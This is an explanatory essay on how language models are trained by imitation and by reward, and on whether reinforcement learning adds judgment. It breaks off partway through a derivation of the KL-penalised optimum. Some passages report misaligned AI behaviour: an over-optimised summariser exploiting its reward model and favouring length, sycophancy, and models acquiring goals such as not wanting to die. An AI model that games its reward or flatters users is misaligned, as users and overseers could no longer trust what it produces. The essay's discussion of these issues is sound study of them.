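# Imitation and reward in the training of language models, and whether reinforcement learning adds judgment

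## How language models are trained by imitation and by reward

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes by drawing a continuation according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. Developers shape the probabilities in two main ways. First they train the model to predict existing text, most of it written by people, which is a form of imitation. Then the model writes its own answers, and the developers score each one and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This second procedure is called reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning once better known for game-playing programs.

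Researchers disagree about what the reward stage contributes. Some hold that it gives a model judgment, the ability to tell better from worse, which imitation could not supply. Others hold that the model had already learned whatever judgment it has from human writing, and that reward only gets the model to use it. Training by imitation and training by reward share most of their mathematics, so the disagreement concerns a few specific differences between them.

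### Learning from other people's text

Models work in tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his course on training language models that the model predicts the next token from the previous ones, and repeating this produces a completion. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token or each whole answer. It is usually written πθ, where θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it.

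To train the model, a program runs it over a passage and looks up, at every position, the probability that the model gave to the token the writer actually put there. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss:

loss = −log πθ(next token | tokens so far)

A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, which makes the writer's token a little more likely, and moves on to more text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the chipmaker NVIDIA trained its model of that name on 20 trillion tokens this way. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a *base model*.

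The formula does not take into account whether the token was a good thing to write. If someone on a forum wrote that the capital of Australia is Sydney, "Sydney" is the target at that position, and training raises its probability there just as it raises the probability of "Canberra" in an encyclopaedia. Learning to act by raising the probability of what a demonstrator did is called *behaviour cloning*. Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a long technical overview of the field, applies the term without qualification to pretraining, where the demonstrators are everyone whose writing is in the corpus.

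A base model can imitate each kind of text in its corpus rather than averaging them, because each probability depends on all the preceding text. It can learn that forum posts often name Sydney as Australia's capital where reference works name Canberra, and continue each accordingly. Developers also choose the corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a model whose training data was all published, describes "quality-aware upsampling", which means repeating the better documents more often. This judgment of quality is made before training, and the loss then weights all the resulting text equally.

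Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It keeps the same loss but changes whom the model imitates, because the data are now pairs of a prompt and a response that somebody considers worth copying. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as minimising −log πθ(y | x) over prompts x and responses y, and class it with behaviour cloning. SFT also has the known weaknesses of behaviour cloning, and Jiang and colleagues stress two of them. First, the result depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. Second, the model trains only on continuing the demonstrators' text, but in use it has to continue its own. One mistake can therefore lead to text unlike any in the demonstrations, and errors compound from there.

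### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning, or *reward training* for short, needs prompts but no model answers. The policy writes a complete answer to a prompt, called a *rollout*, and usually writes several. Some outside procedure scores each one. The training program then subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the typical score on that prompt. What remains is the *advantage*, which is positive for a rollout that did better than usual and negative for one that did worse. Finally the program updates the parameters. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, reduces the family of methods known as policy gradients to a product of two quantities:

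change in θ ∝ A × ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

The first factor, A, is the advantage. The second is the direction in which to move the parameters to make answer y more likely after prompt x. The update makes the answer more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. Imitation uses the same direction. If A is 1 for every answer and the answers come from somebody else's text, the formula describes pretraining. In reward training, the answers are instead the model's own (*on-policy*), and each comes with a number for how good it was.

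The methods in use differ mostly in how they get the baseline. PPO, the older standard, trains a second large network to estimate it. GRPO, now common, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, often about eight, and compares them with each other. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) defines an answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Murphy describes a variant that leaves out the division, because the standard deviation is tiny on very easy or very hard prompts and dividing by it makes the updates unstable. If every answer in the group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is one reason some researchers select prompts of intermediate difficulty.

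The score usually applies to the whole rollout, and GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage. If a solution ends well despite a bad step, training therefore makes that step more likely, along with the sound ones. Some reward models grade intermediate steps, but Murphy notes that they are typically harder to learn.

A small example shows how the two kinds of training differ. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with Sydney 60% of the time, Canberra 30% and Melbourne 10%. (These numbers are illustrative; real models can answer this question.) Models compute probabilities from raw scores called logits, and raising one answer's logit raises its probability and lowers the others. If the model is trained to imitate a corpus, the average push on each answer's logit is the answer's share of the corpus minus the model's current probability for it. If writers in the corpus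 give the three answers in the same proportions as the model, every average push is zero, and further training doesn't change the model.

If the reward is 1 for Canberra and 0 for any other answer, the mean reward is 0.3, because the model answers Canberra 30% of the time. The expected push on an answer's logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the mean.

| Answer | Probability | Reward minus mean | Expected push | After one update | After two |
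|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney (common but wrong) | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.18 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Canberra (right) | 0.3 | +0.7 | +0.21 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Melbourne (other) | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last two columns assume that each update adds the full push to the logit. The right answer overtakes the popular one after two updates. Melbourne's probability hardly changes, because its logit drops only slightly while Sydney's drops a lot.

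Imitation could also train the model to always answer Canberra if a curator first deleted every wrong answer from the corpus, leaving Canberra at 100%. Either way, the information about which answer is right comes from outside the model, through the curator's deletions or through the score. Jiang and colleagues formalize the connection between imitation and reward by writing SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning, in which an implicit reward for matching the demonstration exactly is divided by the probability that the model gave to that answer.

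Because of this division, imitation can teach a model an answer that it never gives, whereas reward training can reinforce an answer only after the model has produced it. If the model gave Canberra a probability of only one in a thousand, a single demonstration would still push Canberra's logit up by 0.999. The expected push from reward would be about 0.001, because the model would almost never write the answer and so would rarely be rewarded for it.

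Scores come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a single number r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so that a lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means choosing its numbers to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The fitted model can then score any number of new answers without further human work. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check does the scoring: the final answer matches a known one, or the code passes its tests. RLVR needs no raters, but it works only where such a check exists. The two also carry different information. An answer key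 rewards Canberra whatever people believe, while a reward model fitted to raters who mostly believed in Sydney would reward Sydney.

Most RLHF objectives also include a *KL penalty*. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here it compares the model being trained with its starting point, usually a frozen copy from before reward training. The penalty subtracts this divergence, times a constant β, from the reward. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a larger β keeps the model near its starting point, while a smaller one gives it more freedom to increase reward. In the example above, moving all probability to Canberra raises the mean reward by 0.7 and adds a penalty of 1.2β, so the complete move is better than no change only if β is below about 0.58. The penalized reward is highest when each answer's probability is proportional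 to its original probability times an exponential of its reward.

The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only for the kind of text on which people compared answers. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* shows what happens when the penalty is too weak. In one post, a 28-year-old wondered if he was too old to start gymnastics. A heavily optimised model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". OpenAI's researchers asked people to rate summaries from models optimised to different degrees, and found that past a certain point more optimisation made the summaries worse.

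### From summaries to current pipelines

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) was an early demonstration that reward could improve on imitation in language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already tuned pretrained models against a reward model, but OpenAI later reported that its raters had often given high marks to mediocre summaries. For the 2020 paper, the researchers first fine-tuned models to reproduce the short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then gathered more than 64,000 comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them and used PPO to optimize the summarizing models against it. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a 12-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation. People preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version to the Reddit users' own 70% of the time, where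 a perfect imitator of those users would have tied at 50%. Part of the margin came from length, because raters liked longer summaries and the model had drifted to writing the longest it could. Controlling for length reduced the figure to 65%.

InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, extended the method from one task to following instructions in general. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call the next-token objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different aim from helping a user. They used about 13,000 prompts for SFT on demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for the reward stage. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but this result reflects the combined effect of demonstrations and reward. InstructGPT also won 73% of the time against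 OpenAI's own supervised baseline, which is a better comparison for judging the reward stage alone. Most of the judges had also supplied the preferences used to train the model, but raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

Both projects began with imitation and ended with a single stage of reward training. Later pipelines have interleaved the two. One example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, whose recipe Lambert describes. The developers began with SFT on more than 100,000 worked solutions from an earlier model trained through RLVR, then ran RLVR until the new model stopped improving. They filtered that model's outputs to get about 800,000 new examples, ran SFT again on those, and finished with reward training that used both automatic checks and preference models.

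*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA's report from October 2026, describes an even more elaborate pipeline. NVIDIA starts the larger of its two models, Super, from the previous generation's base model and trains it on a trillion tokens to match the probabilities of a bigger base model. A "mid-training" stage follows, with 65 billion tokens drawn mostly from code repositories and the discussions attached to code changes, and 10% from transcripts of AI agents at work. For SFT, the solutions to mathematics and science problems come from Kimi K3, the mathematical proofs from DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the competitive-programming solutions from GLM-5.2, all recent Chinese models. NVIDIA then applies RLVR and RLHF, trains specialist versions of the model, and merges the specialists into one.

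The merging step, *on-policy distillation*, combines features of imitation and reward training. A student model writes its own rollouts, as in reward training, but is trained to match a specialist teacher's probabilities at each token, as in imitation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten teachers, each trained with SFT and then GRPO, and reports that this distillation entirely replaced the previous model's mixed reward stage. For tasks without an automatic check, DeepSeek also replaced the usual reward model with the policy itself, which grades answers against written criteria. Reward training improves both the policy's grading and its writing.

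"Imitation" is therefore a less clear label than it was in 2020. When NVIDIA fine-tunes on Kimi K3's solutions, it uses the behaviour-cloning loss, but Kimi K3 was itself trained with reward. In the Australian example, the model would be imitating a corpus that reward training had already shifted towards Canberra. Even the base model may not be a clean starting point. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into the mid-training of Olmo 3's base model to prepare it for the later stages. They point out that the leading open studies of RLVR start from models whose makers have not disclosed their pretraining data, so an apparent gain from reward may come partly from test questions that the base model had already seen. They released a version of Olmo 3 that goes straight from base model to reward training, after removing overlaps between the two sets of data,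 so that others could separate the effects.

### Four things people mean by judgment

The word "judgment" causes as much trouble as "imitation". It covers abilities that come apart in people and could come apart in models too.

One sense of judgment is the ability to choose better outputs. A cook whose soup is good every night has judgment in this sense, even if she can't explain what she does. Reward training works directly on this ability, and the change in answer from Sydney to Canberra is an example.

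Assessing existing work is a different ability from producing it. A restaurant critic, for example, may be a poor cook. A language model uses this ability when it marks an essay or finds the flaw in a proof that somebody else wrote. The policy-gradient update for answering questions does not directly train the ability to assess work, although that ability might improve as a side effect.

Another skill is knowing when one is unsure. Some people giving directions say "left, I think" only when they are unsure of the way, so their "I think" is informative. This skill can be measured as *calibration*, the agreement between a speaker's stated confidence and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is the same for a lucky guess as for an answer based on knowledge.

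The most demanding sense of judgment is evaluating for reasons that hold beyond the training signal. Two pupils might both get top marks from the same teacher, one because he has learned to write a good essay and the other because he has learned what this teacher likes, such as long words or agreement with the teacher's opinions. The corresponding fault in a model, telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy, is called sycophancy. Nobody can tell the pupils apart by their marks until someone else does the marking. Likewise, a high score on the reward that trained a model is weak evidence of judgment in this sense, and testing for it requires tasks or graders that were not used in training.

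## Arguments about whether a learner needs goals to have judgment

If most people who write about Australia's capital call it Sydney, nothing in their text shows that Sydney is the wrong answer. Richard Sutton, who invented several of the main methods of reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, thinks better text would not solve this problem. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a system that only predicts text has no right answers because it has no goal.

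### Sutton's argument from goals

Put in order, the argument is this:

1. Nothing counts as knowledge, or as a better action, without a standard to check it against.
2. A goal provides such a standard. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward.
3. A text predictor has no goal. Its predictions change nothing in the world, and when it later talks to someone, it gets no feedback about what it should have said.
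4. So a text predictor has no right thing to say. It has no prior knowledge either, because prior knowledge is an early guess at a truth that the system can go on to check.

Patel objected that a text predictor has a goal, which is to predict the next token, and that training corrects it whenever it gets one wrong. Sutton replied that the next token is only what some person said. In his view, the model learns what to say but never what the world will do in response, and it doesn't change when a user's reply is unexpected.

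Sutton is right that the model never sees the consequences of its own statements, but it is doubtful that the model therefore has no ground truth. Some web pages print a program followed by its output, so running the program determined the tokens the model has to predict. Tide tables and football results are similar. A model can predict such passages well only if it gets something right about the world, even if second-hand.

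The claim that text predictors lack goals is also disputed. *Goals Without Authors*, from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, argues that a model trained on human writing picks up human goals to some degree, such as not wanting to die. On this account, the model's first goals come from imitation, and reward training then makes it a more coherent agent.

Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to outperform systems that start from human knowledge. He bases this on what he calls the bitter lesson, that over 70 years of AI research, methods that make better use of more computation have repeatedly outperformed methods built on human knowledge. He makes an exception for mathematics, where he accepts that a language model can have the goal of finding a proof.

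By 2026 Sutton was putting the point more mildly. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with Sutton and the co-founder of his new company, he said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends" and have been opposed only in practice. Javed had no objection to any amount of pretraining. Their main complaint was that a model's weights never change after release. That also applies to a model that developers train with reward and then freeze, so the complaint does not favour reward over imitation.

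### Imitation as a starting point for reward

Patel replied at more length a few days later in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He accepts that predicting a person's words is different from learning the truth, but he thinks the first obviously helps with the second. Imitation makes good answers common enough for reward to reinforce them.

Learning from human text makes a model far more likely to produce a correct answer. If a problem has one correct answer, ten tokens long, a model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 will write it about once in 10^50 attempts. A model that has learned from human text and gives each correct token a probability of one half will write it about once in a thousand. Patel points out that reward-trained models have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written whole working applications, and that nobody could have trained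 them to do so from scratch.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, from making the bait to preparing meat that won't poison anyone. Young hunters copy their elders, who copied theirs. Sutton agreed with this account in the interview but called such learning a small addition to trial and error. Even so, Henrich's example shows how imitation can pass on good judgment. Earlier hunters tried bad methods and dropped them, so the apprentice copies practices from which most of the mistakes have already been removed. Human writing is partly like this, because textbooks record the methods that survived, though forums may record the ones that didn't.

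Patel also claims that imitation is a kind of reinforcement learning, with episodes one token long and a reward for predicting the right token. The mathematical link between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning partly supports him and challenges Sutton's position. Sutton must either accept that a reward for matching the next word someone wrote gives a text predictor a standard of right and wrong, or deny that this counts as a reward and explain which rewards do.

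Patel concedes that a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, even when the attempt is tens of thousands of tokens long, and that animals learn much more than that from each encounter with the world. He also expects the eventual successors to language models to follow Sutton's vision. For current models, his account implies that reward training should work well on problems the base model sometimes solves and badly on problems it never solves.

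### What AlphaGo and AlphaZero show

Both sides appeal to the same two programs from Google's DeepMind. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves in records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, started with random moves and learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi entirely by playing against itself.

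For any position, AlphaZero's neural network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses both to look ahead. Training shifts the move probabilities towards the moves that the search favoured, and the estimate towards the result of the game. The estimate is judgment in the sense of assessing a position, and AlphaZero acquired it without any imitation. Sutton, who plays chess, told Patel he was impressed that the program would sacrifice pieces for a positional advantage and wait a long time for the benefit.

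A learner can acquire judgment from reward alone, at least in a game, as AlphaZero did. Starting from imitation doesn't prevent this, since AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games and also acquired judgment. Patel notes that both programs were better than any human, and that AlphaZero was the better of the two. He concludes that with enough training, the human games neither helped nor hurt much.

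Board games are unusually well suited to this sort of learning. The rules are known, so a program can work out what position any move leads to. Each game has a clear result, and playing millions of them takes little compute. Self-play also removes the problem of the 10^50 attempts, because when two equally bad players meet, one of them usually wins. Even a program that starts by playing at random therefore has wins to learn from, while one that wrote proofs at random would have none.

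In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton want to extend reinforcement learning beyond games. They admit that earlier agents of this type did not get from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. They argue that the rewards used to train language models come from "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. A model trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They propose "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. For example, an expert who grades a cake recipe is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was delicious provides a grounded reward.

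"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses a thought experiment to argue that a model can't get past the thinking of the people it learned from by imitation alone. A model that learned to reason from people of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one that learned from people of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which a model that only imitates can't do.

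This argument strongly supports the claim that judgment needs some contact with consequences, but it gives less support to the claim that training shouldn't start from human data. Silver and Sutton's leading example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaGo also learned from human examples before improving through its own experience, as Patel recommends, while AlphaZero used no human games.

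Silver and Sutton's own design for open-ended tasks also relies on human opinion. If a user asks to get fitter, a second neural network sets how much heart rate, sleep and daily steps each count towards the reward, and adjusts these weights in response to the user's feedback. The measurements are grounded, but the choice of what to measure depends on what the user wants. If Silver and Sutton are right about prejudgement, models rewarded by raters should stop improving at about the point where raters can no longer recognise better work, and models rewarded by measured outcomes should improve beyond it.

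### Whether a model can imitate learning itself

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a model couldn't pick up the ability to learn from experience by imitating people who have it, even though people leave written traces of their learning. He leaves aside how much of current models' ability comes from imitation.

Byrnes's central example is a program that learns an Atari game from its score, starting from random play and improving over a million steps. A network like a language model watches the whole process and learns to predict each move. The network then plays on with its weights frozen. The original program, if left running, would keep improving and might find strategies it had never used, but Byrnes thinks the imitator would not. The original improves by changing its weights millions of times, and the imitator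 would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes with fixed weights. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by finding the learning program itself, but a real network can't search through all possible programs.

For people, this means that a model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he is after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning that takes him from one to the other. Such a model might have an expert's current judgment but be unable to develop new standards in a field that nobody has written about.

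Readers of the post raised several objections. One reader argued that a model can write notes to itself, and that reading them back serves much the same purpose as changing its weights. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed and then given linear algebra textbooks to read. Each concept in the textbooks depends on others that were missing from the model's training. Because its weights stay fixed, the model has to work through the material from scratch at every token, and its own notes only add more text to work through in the same way. The reader replied that a capable enough model could write explanations suited to itself, each building on the last, and that reward training could encourage this. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, but nobody has run the experiment.

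Other readers pointed to "algorithm distillation", in which researchers train a network on records of other programs learning. Byrnes says that this work confuses learning a skill from a teacher with learning how to learn. He proposes ending the records while the programs are still improving, then checking whether the network gets better than anything in them. One reader reported a modest, related success, in which a small network that had imitated 50 steps of a standard method for choosing among slot machines went on learning correctly up to step 100. But that method only keeps a running tally for each machine, which is far simpler than what Byrnes has in mind.

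The most important objection here is that the limit comes from the model's architecture rather than from imitation. A standard language model passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can do only a limited number of learning steps in one pass, however it was trained. If so, a model trained by reward and then frozen has the same limit. Byrnes's argument would then support continued learning after release, as Sutton's does, but would not settle what reward training contributes before release.

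### Control over one's own exploration

Some AI researchers argue that judgment comes from having control over outcomes. They focus mainly on taste, the ability to tell which long and uncertain projects are worth starting. On their account, training improves the parts of a network that helped produce the outcome. A model in pretraining has no influence over what text comes next, so it never practises choosing. During reward training it chooses its own approach, and the score reinforces good choices along the way. The model gradually develops an internal evaluator, a sense of which half-finished attempts are promising. The outside score can be imperfect because it only has to keep this evaluator from drifting.

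*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, holds that intelligence developed in nature largely because organisms that could act for themselves had an advantage in learning and solving problems. A classic experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein illustrates this. They raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around, and its movements carried the other in a small gondola, so that both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to avoid drops and to put out their paws when lowered towards a surface.

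The kitten experiment is better evidence that control matters than that reward does, since nobody rewarded the active kitten for walking. A language model can also have control without reward. In on-policy distillation, it writes its own answers but learns from a teacher instead of a score. If control is what matters, this should improve taste about as much as reward training does. Defenders of the account must also assume that predicting other people's verdicts is poor practice for reaching one's own, because human text is full of book reviews, referee reports and arguments about which theory is better, and a model that predicts them well may already have built an evaluator.

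If they are right, a model that works only on questions other people set should become good at solving questions but less good at choosing them. Letting it choose its own questions and scoring the results should close that gap.

### Whether a reward supplies a norm

Philosophers have asked a more general version of Sutton's question, about when a system has standards it can meet or fail to meet. Patrick Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), bases his answer on the system's history. A heart can malfunction because natural selection kept hearts because they pump blood. In the same way, training keeps the network weights that have the right effects, and this gives the network a function it can perform well or badly.

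Imitation, like reward, can give a learner a standard of correctness. Butlin thinks that an image classifier trained on labelled pictures has a function, and therefore a standard of correctness, even though it has no goal. If he is right, Sutton is wrong to infer that without a goal there is no right answer. A text predictor that predicts the wrong word has made an error by the standard of its training.

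What Butlin reserves for reinforcement learning is agency. For him, an agent is a system that has learned to produce some of its outputs because of what they lead to later. His main example is Q-learning, the method behind the Atari program. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate in proportion to an error:

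error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future rewards. Suppose a first move scores nothing but makes possible a second move worth 10 points. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each correction is half the error. After one attempt, the estimate for the second move is 5 and the estimate for the first is still 0. On the next attempt, the error for the first move is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 because it leads to the second move, so its estimate rises to 2.25 even though it scores nothing itself.

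Butlin says that base models are not agents, because during training their outputs have no effect on their later inputs. He also excludes systems that solve slot-machine problems, where each choice earns a reward and changes nothing else. Reward-trained language models are harder for his account to classify, because the result depends on what counts as an action. If a chatbot's whole answer is one action, then answering a single question for a single score is a slot-machine problem, and the model is excluded. If each token is an action, every token changes the situation in which the model picks the next one, and the model qualifies as an agent. A model that spends hours editing files and running programs qualifies either way.

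Defining the right answer by reward doesn't make that standard a good one. Sutton told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary. In chess it is winning, and for a squirrel it may be getting nuts. If the right answer is whatever brings reward, then "Sydney" is the right answer for a model whose raters believe Sydney is the capital of Australia. To the learner, a reward is a pattern linking answers to numbers, and reinforcement learning fits the model to that pattern much as imitation fits it to patterns in text.

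Reward does have one advantage over examples, which is that it can reinforce good work of a kind nobody has done before. Somebody has to find a correct proof before it can be added to a corpus, but a proof checker can verify one that is entirely new. This advantage depends on the model producing such work and the scorer being able to recognise that it is good.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith would say that this still falls short of judgment. In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he separates reckoning, the skilled calculation at which computers excel, from judgment, which requires a commitment to the world itself. Someone with judgment checks a map against the land and throws the map away when the two disagree. On this view, a model that has learned to maximise a score may be committed only to the score. Smith's distinction suggests looking at what a model does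 when its score no longer matches what the score is supposed to measure.

### Whether "genuine" judgment is testable

People who accept all this may still deny that a model has *genuine* judgment. Butlin describes a system trained to copy exactly what a reward-trained agent does in every situation. He holds that the copy is not an agent, because it has the wrong history. *Agency as a functional kind*, a 2026 article in the journal *Mind & Language*, instead defines agency as the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently, so a copy with that ability would qualify whatever its history. The two systems always do the same thing, so no test of behaviour could settle which criterion is correct, and calling only one system's judgment genuine would not describe any difference in what they do.

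Exact copies, however, exist only in thought experiments. A real copy learns from a limited set of demonstrations, so it may behave differently from the original in unfamiliar situations. In those situations, a system's training history is useful evidence about what it will do, and a claim about whether it has genuine judgment becomes a prediction that someone can check.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, argue similarly, using cognitive science's distinction between performance and competence. Performance is how well a system does on a task, and competence is the underlying ability the task is meant to reveal. A model may perform well without that ability because the test questions were in its training data, or because some superficial feature happens to correlate with the right answers. Millière and Buckner also warn that training a model to predict tokens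 doesn't show that predicting tokens is all it does. By the same reasoning, rewarding a model for good answers doesn't show that it can tell which answers are good.

People are most likely to insist on the word "genuine" when they talk about moral judgment, and no such test can measure some of what they mean by it. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada asks whether an agent built on reinforcement learning could deserve praise, blame or punishment for what it does. A model could give excellent moral advice whether the answer is yes or no.

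Moral competence in Millière and Buckner's sense is easier to investigate. Suppose a model says that it is wrong to read a partner's diary. Changing the partner's name or the order of the sentences should not change the verdict, but adding that the partner asked for the diary to be read should. If the verdict changes with the name but not with the request, the model has learned surface patterns in such questions. Researchers could give the same cases to a model before and after reward training, and to a copy trained only on good examples, and compare how reliably their verdicts depend on the morally relevant details.

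## What mathematical results say reward can add

Long before chatbots, researchers who trained robots and game-playing programs by imitation had a mathematical reason to expect the learner to do worse than the demonstrator, because small errors compound, as they can in SFT. This was the classical argument for giving a learner more than demonstrations, though the remedy it led to did not use reward.

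### How errors compound

Suppose a program learns to drive by watching an expert, and picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert got into. Over T steps, it would make about Tε mistakes on average if it stayed in such situations. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the number can be as high as T²ε when it doesn't. The program has T chances to make its first mistake, which can put it somewhere the expert never went, such as halfway onto the verge, and it may then do badly for all the remaining steps.

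*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the exact average number of mistakes for one problem of this kind, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output. One slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip cancels it. If the program slips on one prediction in a thousand, a sequence of 100 outputs contains 4.7 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if each slip made only one output wrong.

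Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The program drives, and the expert records the right action for each situation the program reaches. The program then trains on all the corrections collected so far and drives again. Its total penalty now exceeds the expert's by about uTε, where ε is its error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On a wide road the expert can quickly steer back, so u is small and the extra penalty grows only in proportion to T. On a cliff road one wrong turn can ruin everything that follows, so u is as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

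DAgger uses no reward. The expert supplies the right action but does not score the action the program took. The T² result therefore supports letting a model practise on its own output, which both on-policy distillation and reward training do.

### When imitation avoids the problem

Even that argument is weaker than it looked for a decade. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the ordinary next-token loss can avoid much of the compounding. Earlier analyses counted wrong actions one step at a time. The logarithmic loss adds up over a whole demonstration, so minimising it fits the probabilities of whole answers. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner falls short of the expert's average reward by at most

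8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward an answer can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. The length of the answer does not appear.

This is because the learner and the expert have written the same text until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is writing, and whatever happens after the disagreement can't reduce the reward by more than R.

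The guarantee holds only if the learner's network can, in principle, reproduce the expert exactly. The network must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Finally, R must not grow with length, which is true if the whole answer gets a single mark between 0 and 1. If each step has its own reward, the shortfall grows in proportion to length, rather than to its square.

Human writers don't always continue a text in the same way. When the expert varies like this, halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step also earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. But Foster and colleagues proved that interactive methods like DAgger have the same worst case, so this growth is no reason to prefer them.

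In experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, Foster and colleagues found that imitators did no worse on longer episodes. But on a small language task, closing a string of open brackets in the right order, the imitator got worse as the strings got longer. They attribute this to the expert, since longer strings needed a more complex network.

Exact reproduction is the doubtful condition for language models, because no network reproduces the whole internet exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed that when this condition fails, next-token prediction can settle on a model whose error grows with sequence length, even though the same network could represent a better one. They proved that every method whose loss is a sum over tokens, including interactive imitation, has this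 weakness. The data contain enough information to avoid it, but under a standard cryptographic assumption no efficient algorithm can fully do so, even for a simple class of models.

All these theorems compare the learner with the expert, and none assumes that the expert is good. They address how faithfully a learner can acquire the expert's judgment.

Foster and colleagues construct one case in which evaluation adds something. The expert's behaviour is random and complicated, but the value of each action follows a simple rule. A learner that acts for itself and finds out the value of each available action can match the expert within a few episodes, while one that sees only the expert's actions may need arbitrarily many demonstrations. Attaching the same values to recorded demonstrations does not help, so the learner needs both the evaluation and its own attempts. Foster and colleagues call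 constructions of this type somewhat contrived, but reward training has the same structure, in that the behaviour is complicated and the way of scoring it is simple.

### The best policy under a penalised reward

RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty, and the policy that does this best has an exact formula. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, p(y) for the new probability and r(y) for the reward. The quantity to maximise is

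Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[ p(y) / p₀(y) ]

Now define a candidate policy p* by multiplying each old probability by an exponential of the reward:

p*(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

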